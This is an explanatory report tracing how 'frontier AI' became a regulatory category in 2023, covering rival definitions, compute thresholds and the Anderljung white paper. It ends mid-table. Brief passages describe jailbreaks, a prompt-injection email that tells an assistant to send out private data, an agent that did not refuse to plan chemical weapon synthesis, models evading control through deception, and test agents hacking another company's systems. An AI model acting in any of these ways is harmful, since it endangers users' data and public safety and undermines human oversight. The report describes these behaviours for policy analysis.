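# How "frontier AI" became a regulatory category in 2023

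## The models in question and the policy debate of 2023

"Frontier AI" is a label for the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. In 2023 it moved from papers by AI laboratories and think tanks into official use. Companies made pledges to the White House about their most powerful models, four of those companies set up an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and the British government made frontier AI the subject of an international summit at Bletchley Park. Definitions of the term differed. Some covered models that could be dangerous, others models that matched or exceeded the best then available, and others models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. US states have since begun to write the category into law, so a company's legal duties can now depend on which definition legislators chose.

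### Narrow AI and foundation models

In AI, a model is a large set of numbers that training adjusts until together they turn inputs into useful outputs. AlphaFold and GPT-4 are both models in this sense but have little else in common.

AlphaFold, developed by the London laboratory DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and finding a single shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that takes the order of the amino acids, together with the sequences of related proteins, and returns the positions of the atoms. The team trained it on structures that laboratories had already worked out, then entered it in a blind assessment, in which teams predict unpublished structures.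 AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångström wide. AlphaFold cannot do unrelated tasks such as translating a letter. Systems like this, which do one task or a small set of tasks, are usually called narrow AI.

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company first trained the model to predict the next word or fragment of a word in a huge body of text, then adjusted it using human feedback on its answers. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on about thirty exams without training it specifically for them. It got the top mark in Advanced Placement biology and art history, which American school pupils take for university credit, and 77% on the theory paper for advanced sommeliers. It also gave a fair explanation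 of the joke in a photograph of a smartphone plugged into an obsolete monitor cable. However, it solved only 3 of 45 hard programming puzzles.

OpenAI's best-known result for GPT-4, a score near the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, has not held up well. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a reanalysis by Martinez that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of July test takers and the 45th percentile of qualified attorneys. On the written sections, it fell to the 15th percentile of attorneys. Still, GPT-4 could score near the middle of the legal profession on a bar exam and also pass a wine exam, which makes it a more general system than AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

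A large group at Stanford University had already named this kind of model. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data" that people can adapt "to a wide range of downstream tasks". Adapting it may mean fine-tuning (further training on examples of the new task) or just typing an instruction. The Stanford group pointed out that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, could pick up a task from a written description, though nobody had trained it to do so or expected that it would. They also warned that many products now relied on a few foundation models, so a flaw in one model passed to everything built on it.

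The Stanford researchers who coined "foundation model" rejected "general-purpose model" because it did not convey that such a model is unfinished until someone adapts it. European lawmakers chose "general-purpose AI", meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) avoids that phrase so that readers will not confuse its subject with the EU's. In practice, "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI" overlap almost entirely. For example, GPT-4 is both, and AlphaFold is neither.

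Anderljung and colleagues suggested that training data might count as broad if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks, so a general scrape of the web would qualify but a store of weather records would not. They doubted that this definition was exact enough for a regulation. Some biological models are harder to classify. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps data on AI models, separates specialised systems such as AlphaFold from "protein language models" such as ESM, which are generative models trained on biological sequences. Protein language models use the same method as GPT-4 but, like AlphaFold, deal with biology.

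Narrow AI systems can be dangerous too. Anderljung and colleagues recount how researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it generated more than 40,000 candidates, including some known chemical weapons. GPT-4 and its successors raised a different worry. The developer of a foundation model can finish training it without a full list of what it can do, whereas someone who runs a toxin search knows what the system is for.

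### Training compute

Much of the argument over definitions depends on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* explains as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Floating-point is the format in which computers handle numbers with a decimal point. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s refers to a speed, the number of operations a chip can perform each second, rather than a total.

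Training compute totals are usually written as powers of ten. 10²⁵ is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10²⁶ is ten times as much. OpenAI declined to publish GPT-4's training compute, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the training run, and marks the figure as low-precision. The first model that Epoch AI places above 10²⁶ is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, totals that looked enormous in 2023 would soon look ordinary.

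Policy researchers took an interest in training compute because it rises with a model's ability and because a developer knows it early. OpenAI demonstrated the link between compute and performance with GPT-4. Its engineers trained a series of small models, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they extended the curve and accurately predicted its final loss. They predicted its success rate on a set of programming problems in much the same way.

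Specific abilities were harder to predict. On one reasoning task in the same report, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A company can therefore plan its compute to within a small margin and forecast general performance from it fairly well, but may still be surprised by a specific ability. This matters to governments because the abilities that concern them most are specific ones, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

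### Why a law needs a category

A legislature that wants to regulate models like GPT-4 without adding rules for spam filters has to define which models it means. The literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* explains that a statutory definition sets both the scope of a law and the authority of the agency that enforces it. If a model falls outside the definition, the law places no obligations on its developer, however alarming the model may be. Courts in many countries also interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so judges may understand "frontier" differently than AI engineers do.

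A legal definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulating, given the law's purpose, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. Suppose a legislature fears AI-assisted chemical weapons and writes a rule for all foundation models. The rule would be over-inclusive because it would burden the maker of a modest language model that helps children with spelling, and under-inclusive because it would miss the toxin-hunting drug system. Anderljung and colleagues would not be very concerned by this omission, because they think that existing laws should already deal with people who set out to build dangerous narrow models, and that legislators should fix those laws where they fall short.

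They also say a legal definition should be precise, understandable to non-experts, practicable (easy to apply to a given case) and flexible enough to survive technical change. These requirements conflict. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which officials defined by a speed of 195 million theoretical operations per second. This definition was precise, but ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and according to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* the government had to revise the figure six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s had the opposite problem of being too narrow. It banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could send warheads through space without technically putting them in orbit.

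Rules for AI may bind a company while it is building a model, before anyone has used it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want a definition that works *ex ante*, so that a developer knows before training begins whether the rule will apply. This further requirement causes most of the difficulty, because the test has to rest on things the developer plans, such as the data, algorithms and compute, and not on what the finished model turns out to do.

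A rule could cover any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. This targets the harm directly, but a company might learn that its model is covered only after spending tens of millions of dollars making it. A rule could instead set a compute threshold, covering any model trained with more than, say, 10²⁶ FLOP. A company can check its training plans against that number in advance, but the number doesn't measure harm. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that this much compute alone would cost roughly $100 million at 2023 prices. Heim and Koessler write that nobody is sure how much risk goes with a given amount of compute, so a low threshold may cover models that pose little risk and a high one may miss dangerous models.

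Anderljung and colleagues conceded in 2023 that there was no rigorous way to tell in advance whether a planned model would be both broad and dangerous. They expected any definition adopted under that uncertainty to cover too many models, so they proposed pairing it with clear exemptions for models that plainly pose no such danger.

### From GPT-4 to Bletchley

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter whose signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The signatories had no accepted term for the class of model they meant, so they defined it by comparison with a specific product. At the end of May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and many researchers signed a one-sentence statement that listed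 the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement used only the general term "AI", which also covers systems such as AlphaFold and spam filters.

The fears behind these appeals were more specific than their wording. Toner and Fist, two think-tank researchers who ran workshops on the subject that summer, report that scientists including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio thought that systems not much more advanced than the best then available might help people carry out cyber, chemical or biological attacks, or might copy themselves and act on their own. Toner and Fist add that experts disagreed about whether and when this would happen.

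Google and Microsoft published policy agendas, academics and company staff wrote a joint white paper, and legislators and campaign groups drafted bills. Toner and Fist judged that none of these proposals was ready to become law. One of the two questions they set for their workshops was how regulation should define frontier AI, and the first conclusion they report is that a satisfactory answer is hard to find. The participants included sceptics of such regulation. Staff from Microsoft and OpenAI served as technical contributors, and Toner sat unpaid on OpenAI's non-profit board, so the difficulty was apparent even to people close to the companies.

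The European Union was further along, but its draft law was organised around uses, and GPT-4 has no fixed use. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT. Under the proposal, an AI system for sorting job applicants, for instance, would carry heavier duties than one that recommends films. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 added duties for providers of foundation models, and negotiations with the member states ran on until December. The Act came into force only in August 2024, and it used the term "general-purpose AI". Europe therefore had no finished text for other governments to borrow from while they were taking up the word "frontier".

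*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, and finds that people often used "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably. "Frontier" still caught on quickly. The eight texts below appeared within about five months, beginning with *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper by researchers led by Google DeepMind. Only the American executive order used a different term, "dual-use foundation model", for the models it covered.

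| Date in 2023 | Document | Who issued it | What kind of text it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | *Model evaluation for extreme risks* | Researchers led by Google DeepMind | Research paper |
| 6 July | *Frontier AI Regulation* | Anderljung and colleagues | White paper |
| 21 July | Voluntary commitments | Seven AI companies, at the White House | Company pledges |
| 26 July | Announcement of the Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Founding statement of an industry body |
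| September | New name for the Foundation Model Taskforce: Frontier AI Taskforce | UK government | Renaming of a government unit |
| September | Introduction to the AI Safety Summit | UK government | Briefing paper for the summit |
| 30 October | Executive Order 14110 | US President Joe Biden | Order to federal agencies |
| 1 November | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the European Union | Joint statement without legal force |

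## Where the term "frontier AI" came from

"Frontier" was an ordinary adjective long before anyone used it for a class of AI models. Shortly before the Bletchley summit in 2023, Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, looked for the phrase "frontier AI" in the Oxford English Dictionary, the news archive Nexis and the academic index Scopus. She described the search in *Frontier AI*, a post on the blog Making Science Public.

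The dictionary had no entry for "frontier AI", but it defined the adjective "frontier" as "at the forefront or cutting edge of research or technology; pioneering, innovative." It gave two examples, both admiring in tone. In the first, from 1955, a writer in the American magazine *Ordnance* places guided missiles at the frontier of technology. In the second, from August 2018, a Twitter user lists AI, blockchain and biometrics among "frontier technologies" that could help with health and development. Nerlich links this usage to the American myth of the frontier, which runs from the Wild West to Vannevar Bush's "endless frontier" of science in the 1940s and on to Star Trek.

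Nexis was harder to search. Nerlich looked for "frontier AI" and "frontier artificial intelligence" from 2006 onwards and had to skim hundreds of irrelevant results that called AI the next, the new or the final frontier. Real matches began around 2018, and quite a few came from Chinese news sources. On 12 March 2018 *China Daily* reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, had promised to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". A month later *CIO Magazine* wrote that China was leading in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". Scopus returned nine articles for "frontier AI" and three for "frontier artificial intelligence". The earliest article in each group dates from 2019 and has Chinese authors. One is about medicine and the other about finance.

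In all of these texts, "frontier" means "cutting-edge". The finance researchers even counted expert systems, which were already decades old, among their frontier technologies. The writers were aware of risks. Wan wanted research into laws on privacy, employment and national security, and the medical researchers wanted a global ethical framework. But their worries were about uses of AI in hospitals and workplaces, and they wrote about frontier AI "research", "applications", "technologies" or "issues", never about a frontier AI *model*. These are early uses of the words, but they do not refer to the category that governments later adopted.

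Nerlich acknowledged that her search was rough, adding "More research needed!" after the Chinese results. Her search phrases did not include "frontier model", the form that the Frontier Model Forum and later statutes use. AI laboratories also publish much of their work as preprints and posts on their own websites, which newspaper archives and journal indexes cover poorly. Her account jumps from 2019 to July 2023, omitting the months in which AI researchers gave the word a technical meaning.

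### How the laboratories used the word

In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) used "frontier" as a familiar word for "leading". It discussed "frontier AI developers" and what a company should do before "a frontier training run" without explaining either phrase. It called for developers to test new models for abilities that could contribute to extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It did define the frontier itself, to identify where such risks would be concentrated in the near term.

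The paper "Model evaluation for extreme risks" loosely defines the frontier as models that are both "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models" and "different from other models" in their scale, design or resulting mix of abilities and behaviours.

The capability condition compares a model with a group average, so a model can meet it while trailing the best system. Shevlane and colleagues admit in a footnote that working out this average "would involve many judgement calls" about which tests to include and how much weight to give each. Depending on those choices, a model that writes excellent code but poor prose could meet the condition or miss it. Shevlane and colleagues include the condition because a more capable model can do more kinds of task, which creates more ways to cause harm. They add that mass harm is normally hard to cause and that even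 well-resourced terrorist groups often fail at it.

The definition requires a frontier model to differ from existing ones because researchers understand novel models less well, whether the novelty is a new architecture, a new alignment technique (a method of getting a model to behave as intended) or sheer size. If a company trained a near-replica of a leading model that outsiders had used and probed for a year, the replica would be as useful to a criminal as the original. The definition still leaves it out, because testers already know roughly what it can do. It also leaves out a small experimental model with a strange design, because that model is not capable enough. The remaining models are both powerful and poorly understood, so a tester with limited time should look at them first.

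The condition that a model be different would make an awkward legal test. No two training runs produce quite the same model, so a strict regulator could treat every new model as different, and the condition would exclude nothing. A developer that wanted to avoid the label could argue that its model only repeats known methods. The word "loosely" suggests that Shevlane and colleagues were not trying to settle such arguments.

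Neither condition involves danger. Shevlane and colleagues do think that extreme risks will be concentrated at the frontier in the near term, but this is a claim about frontier models, not part of the term's definition. They deal with danger separately, in a list of nine dangerous capabilities that runs from hacking to a model's ability to spread copies of itself. They also offer a rule of thumb, under which a model is highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims its developers never intended. One of their diagrams connects the frontier to danger by showing developers pushing the frontier outward, with larger training runs and better algorithms, toward models that could pose extreme risks.

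From there, "frontier" could easily come to mean the risky models themselves. The main text of *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* treats the definition as a comparison with other models, while an appendix groups it with a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

Other writing from the laboratories uses "frontier" in its plain sense of "leading". Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told US senators that the company exists in large part because it believes safety research on "frontier" AI systems (his quotation marks) is necessary. He meant that safety researchers need advanced systems to study. The laboratories also used other terms. Two of OpenAI's 2023 posts are titled "Planning for AGI and beyond" and "Governance of superintelligence", and Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) discusses the arrival of "transformative AI systems". Microsoft preferred "highly capable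 foundation model" in its May policy paper.

Think tanks were meanwhile using the word in other ways. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, answered a request for comments that the White House science office had issued in May. The first section of GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* is about "Risks from frontier AI models". GovAI used "frontier AI models" to mean "highly capable foundation models", but an official reading the heading would have seen the term used for a hazard.

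The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, focused more on hardware. In a submission of 20 July, CNAS (2023) recommended setting thresholds for "frontier models", tracking the data centres that could produce them efficiently, and checking customers who use large amounts of computing power. For these purposes, a frontier model is in effect one whose training is large enough for officials to detect. Anderljung and colleagues had already made possible danger part of the definition in their white paper of 6 July.

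### Who coined the term

On 16 October 2023 the British government announced on Twitter the agenda for the summit's opening day. Jack Stilgoe, an academic who works on responsible innovation, complained that ministers had let the AI industry set the agenda, and wrote, "The term 'Frontier AI' was coined by Open AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked him for a source. Ó hÉigeartaigh said the first proper definition he could find was in the July white paper, which had "a few OpenAI coauthors, but predominantly others", and he understood that people had used the term earlier. Nerlich, whose search for the term's origin began with this exchange, does not record Stilgoe giving a source.

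Ó hÉigeartaigh described the white paper correctly. Of its 24 authors, four gave OpenAI as an affiliation and a fifth had worked for the company as a contractor. Others came from universities, think tanks, a law firm, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and neither of the two corresponding authors worked for OpenAI. Stilgoe's mistake is understandable, because OpenAI published the paper on its website at the same time as the preprint appeared, and in the abstract Anderljung and colleagues refer to "what we term 'frontier AI' models", which sounds as if they were coining the phrase.

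The later paper built on the May paper. Seven people co-wrote both, including Markus Anderljung, and the May paper already used the terms "frontier models" and "frontier AI developers" and defined the frontier. Ó hÉigeartaigh's date is therefore slightly late, unless the May paper's definition, which it called loose, does not count as a proper one. The May paper had 21 authors, of whom ten worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic.

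The term was in print by 2018, and OpenAI's staff were a minority of the people who wrote each of the two 2023 definitions. Nerlich noticed that the British government's September announcement about the Frontier AI Taskforce matches a post that Anderljung, Jonas Schuett and Robert Trager wrote for GovAI on 10 July. Both describe "highly capable foundation models" whose dangerous capabilities could "severely threaten public safety and global security". The government therefore did not take its wording from OpenAI's publications in particular.

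This evidence does not show who first used "frontier model" in a meeting or a company memo, and it could have been someone at OpenAI. But Stilgoe did not give the evidence his claim needs. The evidence does support a weaker claim, that company employees did much of the early work of defining the term, even if no single company invented it. Thirteen of the May paper's 21 authors worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

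### The rival names

Officials could have chosen a different term, and that would have changed which companies a rule covered and when it began to apply to them. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 guide for people who talk to policymakers about extreme risks from AI, lists several alternatives.

The British government first used the term "foundation model", announcing £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. In September it explained that the taskforce's new name reflected "the focus on 'Frontier AI'". A rule for foundation models would apply to everyone who trains one, however powerful the model. But it would suit the way companies build AI products, because a legislature could give some duties to the firm that trains the model and others to the firms that adapt it. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* rates "foundation model" and "general-purpose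 AI system" among the more suitable terms of their type, because such systems already exist and neither term limits what they can do.

"General-purpose AI" is similarly broad. The draft EU definition covered systems usable in "a wide range of applications" for which nobody had specifically designed them. This includes GPT-4 and would include a far more powerful successor, so a legislature that adopts the term must either treat the two alike or add an upper tier. The EU eventually added one, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, that phrase, the American "dual-use foundation model" and "frontier model" are not synonyms, but all three are meant to single out the most advanced systems, which raise regulatory problems that lesser ones do not. Anderljung and colleagues likewise called frontier AI "a related but narrower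 class" than general-purpose AI, with capabilities that are "relatively advanced and novel".

The guide used "advanced AI" by default because the phrase is neutral and free of jargon, but it has little specific meaning. One expert quoted there used it for systems significantly more sophisticated than any in existence, while another used it interchangeably with "frontier AI" for the best systems of the day. A law on advanced AI would have applied to no model in 2023 under the first definition, but to GPT-4 immediately under the second. The guide also asks what percentage of systems would count as advanced now and in a few years, which a legislature would have to answer before it could use the term in a law.

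"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, though *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* lists more than a dozen definitions. A rule that takes effect only when AGI arrives invites argument about whether it has arrived. The term may also make a policy sound like science fiction, and officials may put off a problem that seems remote. The expert in *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* who kept "advanced AI" for systems well beyond existing ones was also wary of wording that implies risk becomes catastrophic at a single point. Even OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever regretted the company's commitment to "AGI", because the term "emphasizes generality above all else". He pointed out that GPT-3 was general, but nobody felt comfortable calling it AGI.

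*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* sets out a democratic argument for using the term "AGI" instead. Several companies were openly trying to build AGI. If officials use the term, voters can ask whether they want that goal pursued at all, even if they doubt that the companies will succeed. "Frontier AI" directs attention to the safety of the next model and makes it easier to leave out the question of whether to pursue AGI.

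"Frontier" had practical advantages over the other names. In its everyday sense it covers only a few models at any moment, so a rule based on it seemed likely to leave most of the industry alone. The word also had good associations in Washington, from Kennedy's "New Frontier" to the proposed Endless Frontier Act, though one person told the guide's author that it brought American expansion and colonialism to mind. Nerlich compared it to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, since "frontier" can suggest either pioneering work or a threat to human existence, which meant that both companies and worried officials could be comfortable with it.

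The weakness of the term's everyday sense is that GPT-4 stops being a frontier model once a much more powerful successor is out, even though it can still do everything it did before. Models behind the frontier are also available to a larger and more varied set of people. According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Seger and others preferred "highly capable foundation models" because a model keeps that description when a rival overtakes it. The July 2023 definition avoids the problem by making possible danger the test. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* points out that a future model that was powerful by 2023 standards but well behind its contemporaries would presumably still count as frontier AI under that definition, though not in the ordinary sense of the word.

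## Frontier AI as models that could be dangerous

In their white paper of 6 July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI as very capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities", serious enough to create severe risks to public safety. By severe risks they meant significant physical harm, or the disruption of key societal functions on a global scale, whether through deliberate misuse or by accident.

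The paper's wording varies. The introduction adds "global security" to public safety, and an appendix on legal definitions requires "good reason to believe" that a model could have such capabilities. The appendix wording is more demanding. Almost any large model might turn out to be dangerous in the loosest sense of "could", but a regulator who had to show good reason would need some evidence about the particular model or how its developer planned to train it.

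### Why "could", and why only foundation models

Many of the requirements that Anderljung and colleagues proposed for developers would apply before anyone knows what a model can do. A developer would assess the risks before training and let outside experts test the model before release. A rule limited to models with proven dangerous capabilities would apply only after those tests. In July 2023 it would also have covered nothing, since Anderljung and colleagues judged that no deployed foundation model yet appeared dangerous enough. They advised regulators to assume that the next generation could be. As proxies for that potential danger, they suggested looking for models that advance the state of the art and, as a first approximation, models trained with a very large amount of compute.

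The word "could" also covers capabilities that appear only after a model's release. Customers fine-tune the model, users discover that it solves more problems when asked to reason step by step, and programmers improve its performance by connecting it to a calculator or a search engine. A model that looked harmless at release might be dangerous a year later, even if its developer had changed nothing.

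The definition covers only foundation models because of how companies distribute them. A developer typically offers such a model to everyone, through a chatbot or an interface for programmers. Other firms then build it into products that the developer never planned, possibly in hospitals or power stations, so a regulator has no short list of users to supervise.

The definition leaves out narrow models because someone who builds a dangerous one, such as the toxin search, intends the harm or can at least foresee it, which makes that person easier to hold liable. The exclusion depends on the breadth of the model, so a foundation model still counts as frontier AI if someone could fine-tune it to pose a severe risk in only one narrow field.

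This reasoning suits a toxin search better than it suits newer biological models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two "genome language models", Evo 1 and Evo 2, to compose complete genomes, and that 16 of the designs became working viruses that killed the bacterium *E. coli*. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) makes clear that these viruses infect bacteria, not people. But the developer of a genome model may have no harmful aim and may not know everything the model can design, so the point about state of mind is much weaker here. A collection of DNA sequences also looks narrow under the white paper's test of broad training data. A stand-in based on compute might also miss these models, which the Hindustan Times describes as relatively lightweight. The definition therefore leaves such models to other laws.

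### Four examples of dangerous capabilities

Anderljung and colleagues admit that it is unclear where the line for "sufficiently dangerous" should fall, and offer four examples instead.

Of the dangerous capabilities listed in the 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation", helping a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons was the closest to existing evidence at the time. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers gave an agent built on a language model access to the internet, the ability to run code and remote control of an automated laboratory. In some cases the agent did not refuse to plan and carry out workable methods of making illegal drugs and chemical weapons. The paper also lists unprecedented skill at cyberattacks, which could cause catastrophic harm, but concedes that the same skill might help defenders more than attackers if defenders find and repair flaws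 faster than attackers exploit them. It also includes evading human control through deception, though it says nobody knows whether models will develop in that direction.

The remaining example, persuasive disinformation that a model tailors to each individual and spreads with little instruction, fits the definition worst. Propaganda can damage a society, but it is hard to tell when it has disrupted key functions on a global scale, and even harder to trace the disruption to one model. To cover this example, a regulator would probably have to lower the threshold for severity, and many more models would then qualify.

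Anderljung and colleagues also judge a model's danger by how much it adds to what people could already do. If instructions for a weapon are easy to find, a model does not become dangerous by repeating them. Stronger defences, such as better screening by companies that sell DNA, could make the same model less risky. Both points are sensible, but they mean that a model can enter or leave the category without changing. They also require a regulator to know how much a determined amateur can do with a search engine, which takes experiments on people as well as on models.

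### The argument for special rules

Most AI rules in force or under discussion in 2023 applied to particular settings, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues argue that such rules would miss some of the gravest risks from frontier AI because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably make a released model safe, and models spread.

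**Unexpected capabilities.** Developers can forecast how a model's overall error will fall as they add compute and data, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but some individual abilities improve abruptly. Researchers comparing language models of increasing size have seen this in unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and modular arithmetic (sums that wrap round, like the hours on a clock).

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that this suddenness is a "mirage" created by how researchers score the tests. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of a perfect answer is *p*¹⁰, which is about 0.1% at *p* = 0.5, 11% at 0.8 and 60% at 0.95. Steady improvement on individual digits therefore looks like a sudden leap on a test that accepts only perfect answers. The leap disappears if researchers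 score each answer by how close it is to the correct one.

Anderljung and colleagues give two replies. First, the results that matter are often all-or-nothing, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Second, nobody knows in advance which smooth measure will predict those results. If a model multiplies where it should have divided, its answer can be scored as nearly right because it made only one mistake, or as badly wrong because the number is far off, and the choice of score changes the forecast.

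These replies do not show that abilities emerge suddenly, but the case for regulation does not depend on that. Even if every ability improves smoothly, a regulator still has to know which measure tracks the ability to plan a chemical synthesis, and what value would make a model useful to a poisoner. The premise would be much weaker if researchers worked this out, and Anderljung and colleagues hoped for laws that would predict dangerous capabilities from a model's data, algorithm and compute. Developers still could not do this by August 2026, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among the limits of its assessment that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

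The premise also has a simpler version that does not involve emergence. A foundation model can attempt far more tasks than anyone can test. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction, a fault nobody had documented. The fault is trivial, but it shows how long a behaviour can go undetected in a widely used model.

**Safe deployment.** Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. In prompt injection, attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads, such as text in an email telling the recipient's AI assistant to send out private data. Anderljung and colleagues add that harm often depends on context a developer cannot see, since the same fluent copywriting can serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign. Developers also cannot write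 specific safeguards against abilities they have not discovered.

Developers have since made progress on this. Anthropic (2026) reports that, in a prompt-injection benchmark, an attacker given 15 attempts had an 83.2% chance of success against Claude Haiku 4.5, 7.1% against its successor Haiku 5.5, and 1.0% against the larger Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, which the company was about to release that September, refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of jailbreak tests for hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The companies ran these tests on their own models, and Astra still failed to refuse about one forbidden request in twelve. OpenAI adds filters and monitoring to catch such requests. So the premise still holds, but it now concerns how often safeguards fail rather than whether they work at all.

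In September 2026, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The company could do this because it runs the models itself and can monitor how customers use them.

**Proliferation.** Once copies of a model are in other hands, its developer loses that control. Training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but using a finished one costs very little by comparison, so far more people can misuse such a model than can build it. Anderljung and colleagues describe how models spread through open release, theft and imitation, and give five cases:

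| Original | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (Nvidia) | Nvidia released it openly, and fake social media accounts used its invented faces | Immediate |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind) | OpenFold, an open reproduction | About 2 years |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Gopher, a stronger DeepMind model | About 7 months |
| LLaMa (Meta) | Users posted the model online | About 1 week |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Alpaca, a Stanford imitation that cost under $600 | About 3 months |

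These cases are less persuasive than the table suggests. StyleGAN, which generates pictures of faces, and AlphaFold are narrow models, which the definition excludes. Gopher was built by DeepMind, which a regulator could easily find. Later research found that Alpaca's method did not match the abilities of the larger model it imitated, as a footnote acknowledges. Only LLaMa fits the argument. Meta gave the model only to researchers who applied for it, and within a week people had put it on several websites where anyone could download it.

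Anderljung and colleagues do not oppose open release in general. They call it "an important public good" that lets academics study large models and hold companies to account. They compare their proposal to the practice of security researchers, who keep quiet about a software flaw until the manufacturer has had time to fix it. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a software manufacturer, a model developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

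The three premises strengthen one another, since an unnoticed ability matters more if users can get past the safeguards, and more still if the developer cannot take the model back. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulation should begin during development, pointing out that thieves can steal a model before release and that companies use new models internally first. Events in 2026 added another reason. OpenAI reports that its agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, and it now treats harmful action by a model without a malicious user as a risk during development as well as after release.

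### Standards, visibility and compliance

Anderljung and colleagues propose regulation with three building blocks. The first is a process for writing safety standards, which governments could later make binding. Academics, ethicists and consumer representatives would take part in it alongside AI companies. The second is visibility for regulators into what developers are doing, through disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. The third is a way to make companies comply.

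"Frontier AI Regulation" describes several ways to enforce compliance. Companies could certify themselves, which the paper describes as probably insufficient on its own. An authority could publish the names of offenders, fine them or bar them from the market. Under the strictest option, a developer would need a government licence to release a frontier model widely, as a drug company needs approval to sell a drug. Developers might also need a licence to train a model. Licences for development are rarer, but the United States requires special certification for experimental aircraft and registration for most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens.

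Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing, the most intrusive option, would be excessive for the models of 2023 and would be justified only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures looked inadequate. They also warned that rules written too early could entrench a poor understanding of the technology, that licences could concentrate power in the companies that obtained them, and that regulators who relied on industry for expertise might come to favour it.

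They wanted the treatment of each model to follow from a risk assessment, with four possible results. ("Weights" in the table are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run it.)

| Result of assessment | Their example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers primary-school biology questions and some harder ones | No further frontier restrictions |
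| None found, but real uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Careful monitoring and limits on who receives the weights, with possible clearance after about a year |
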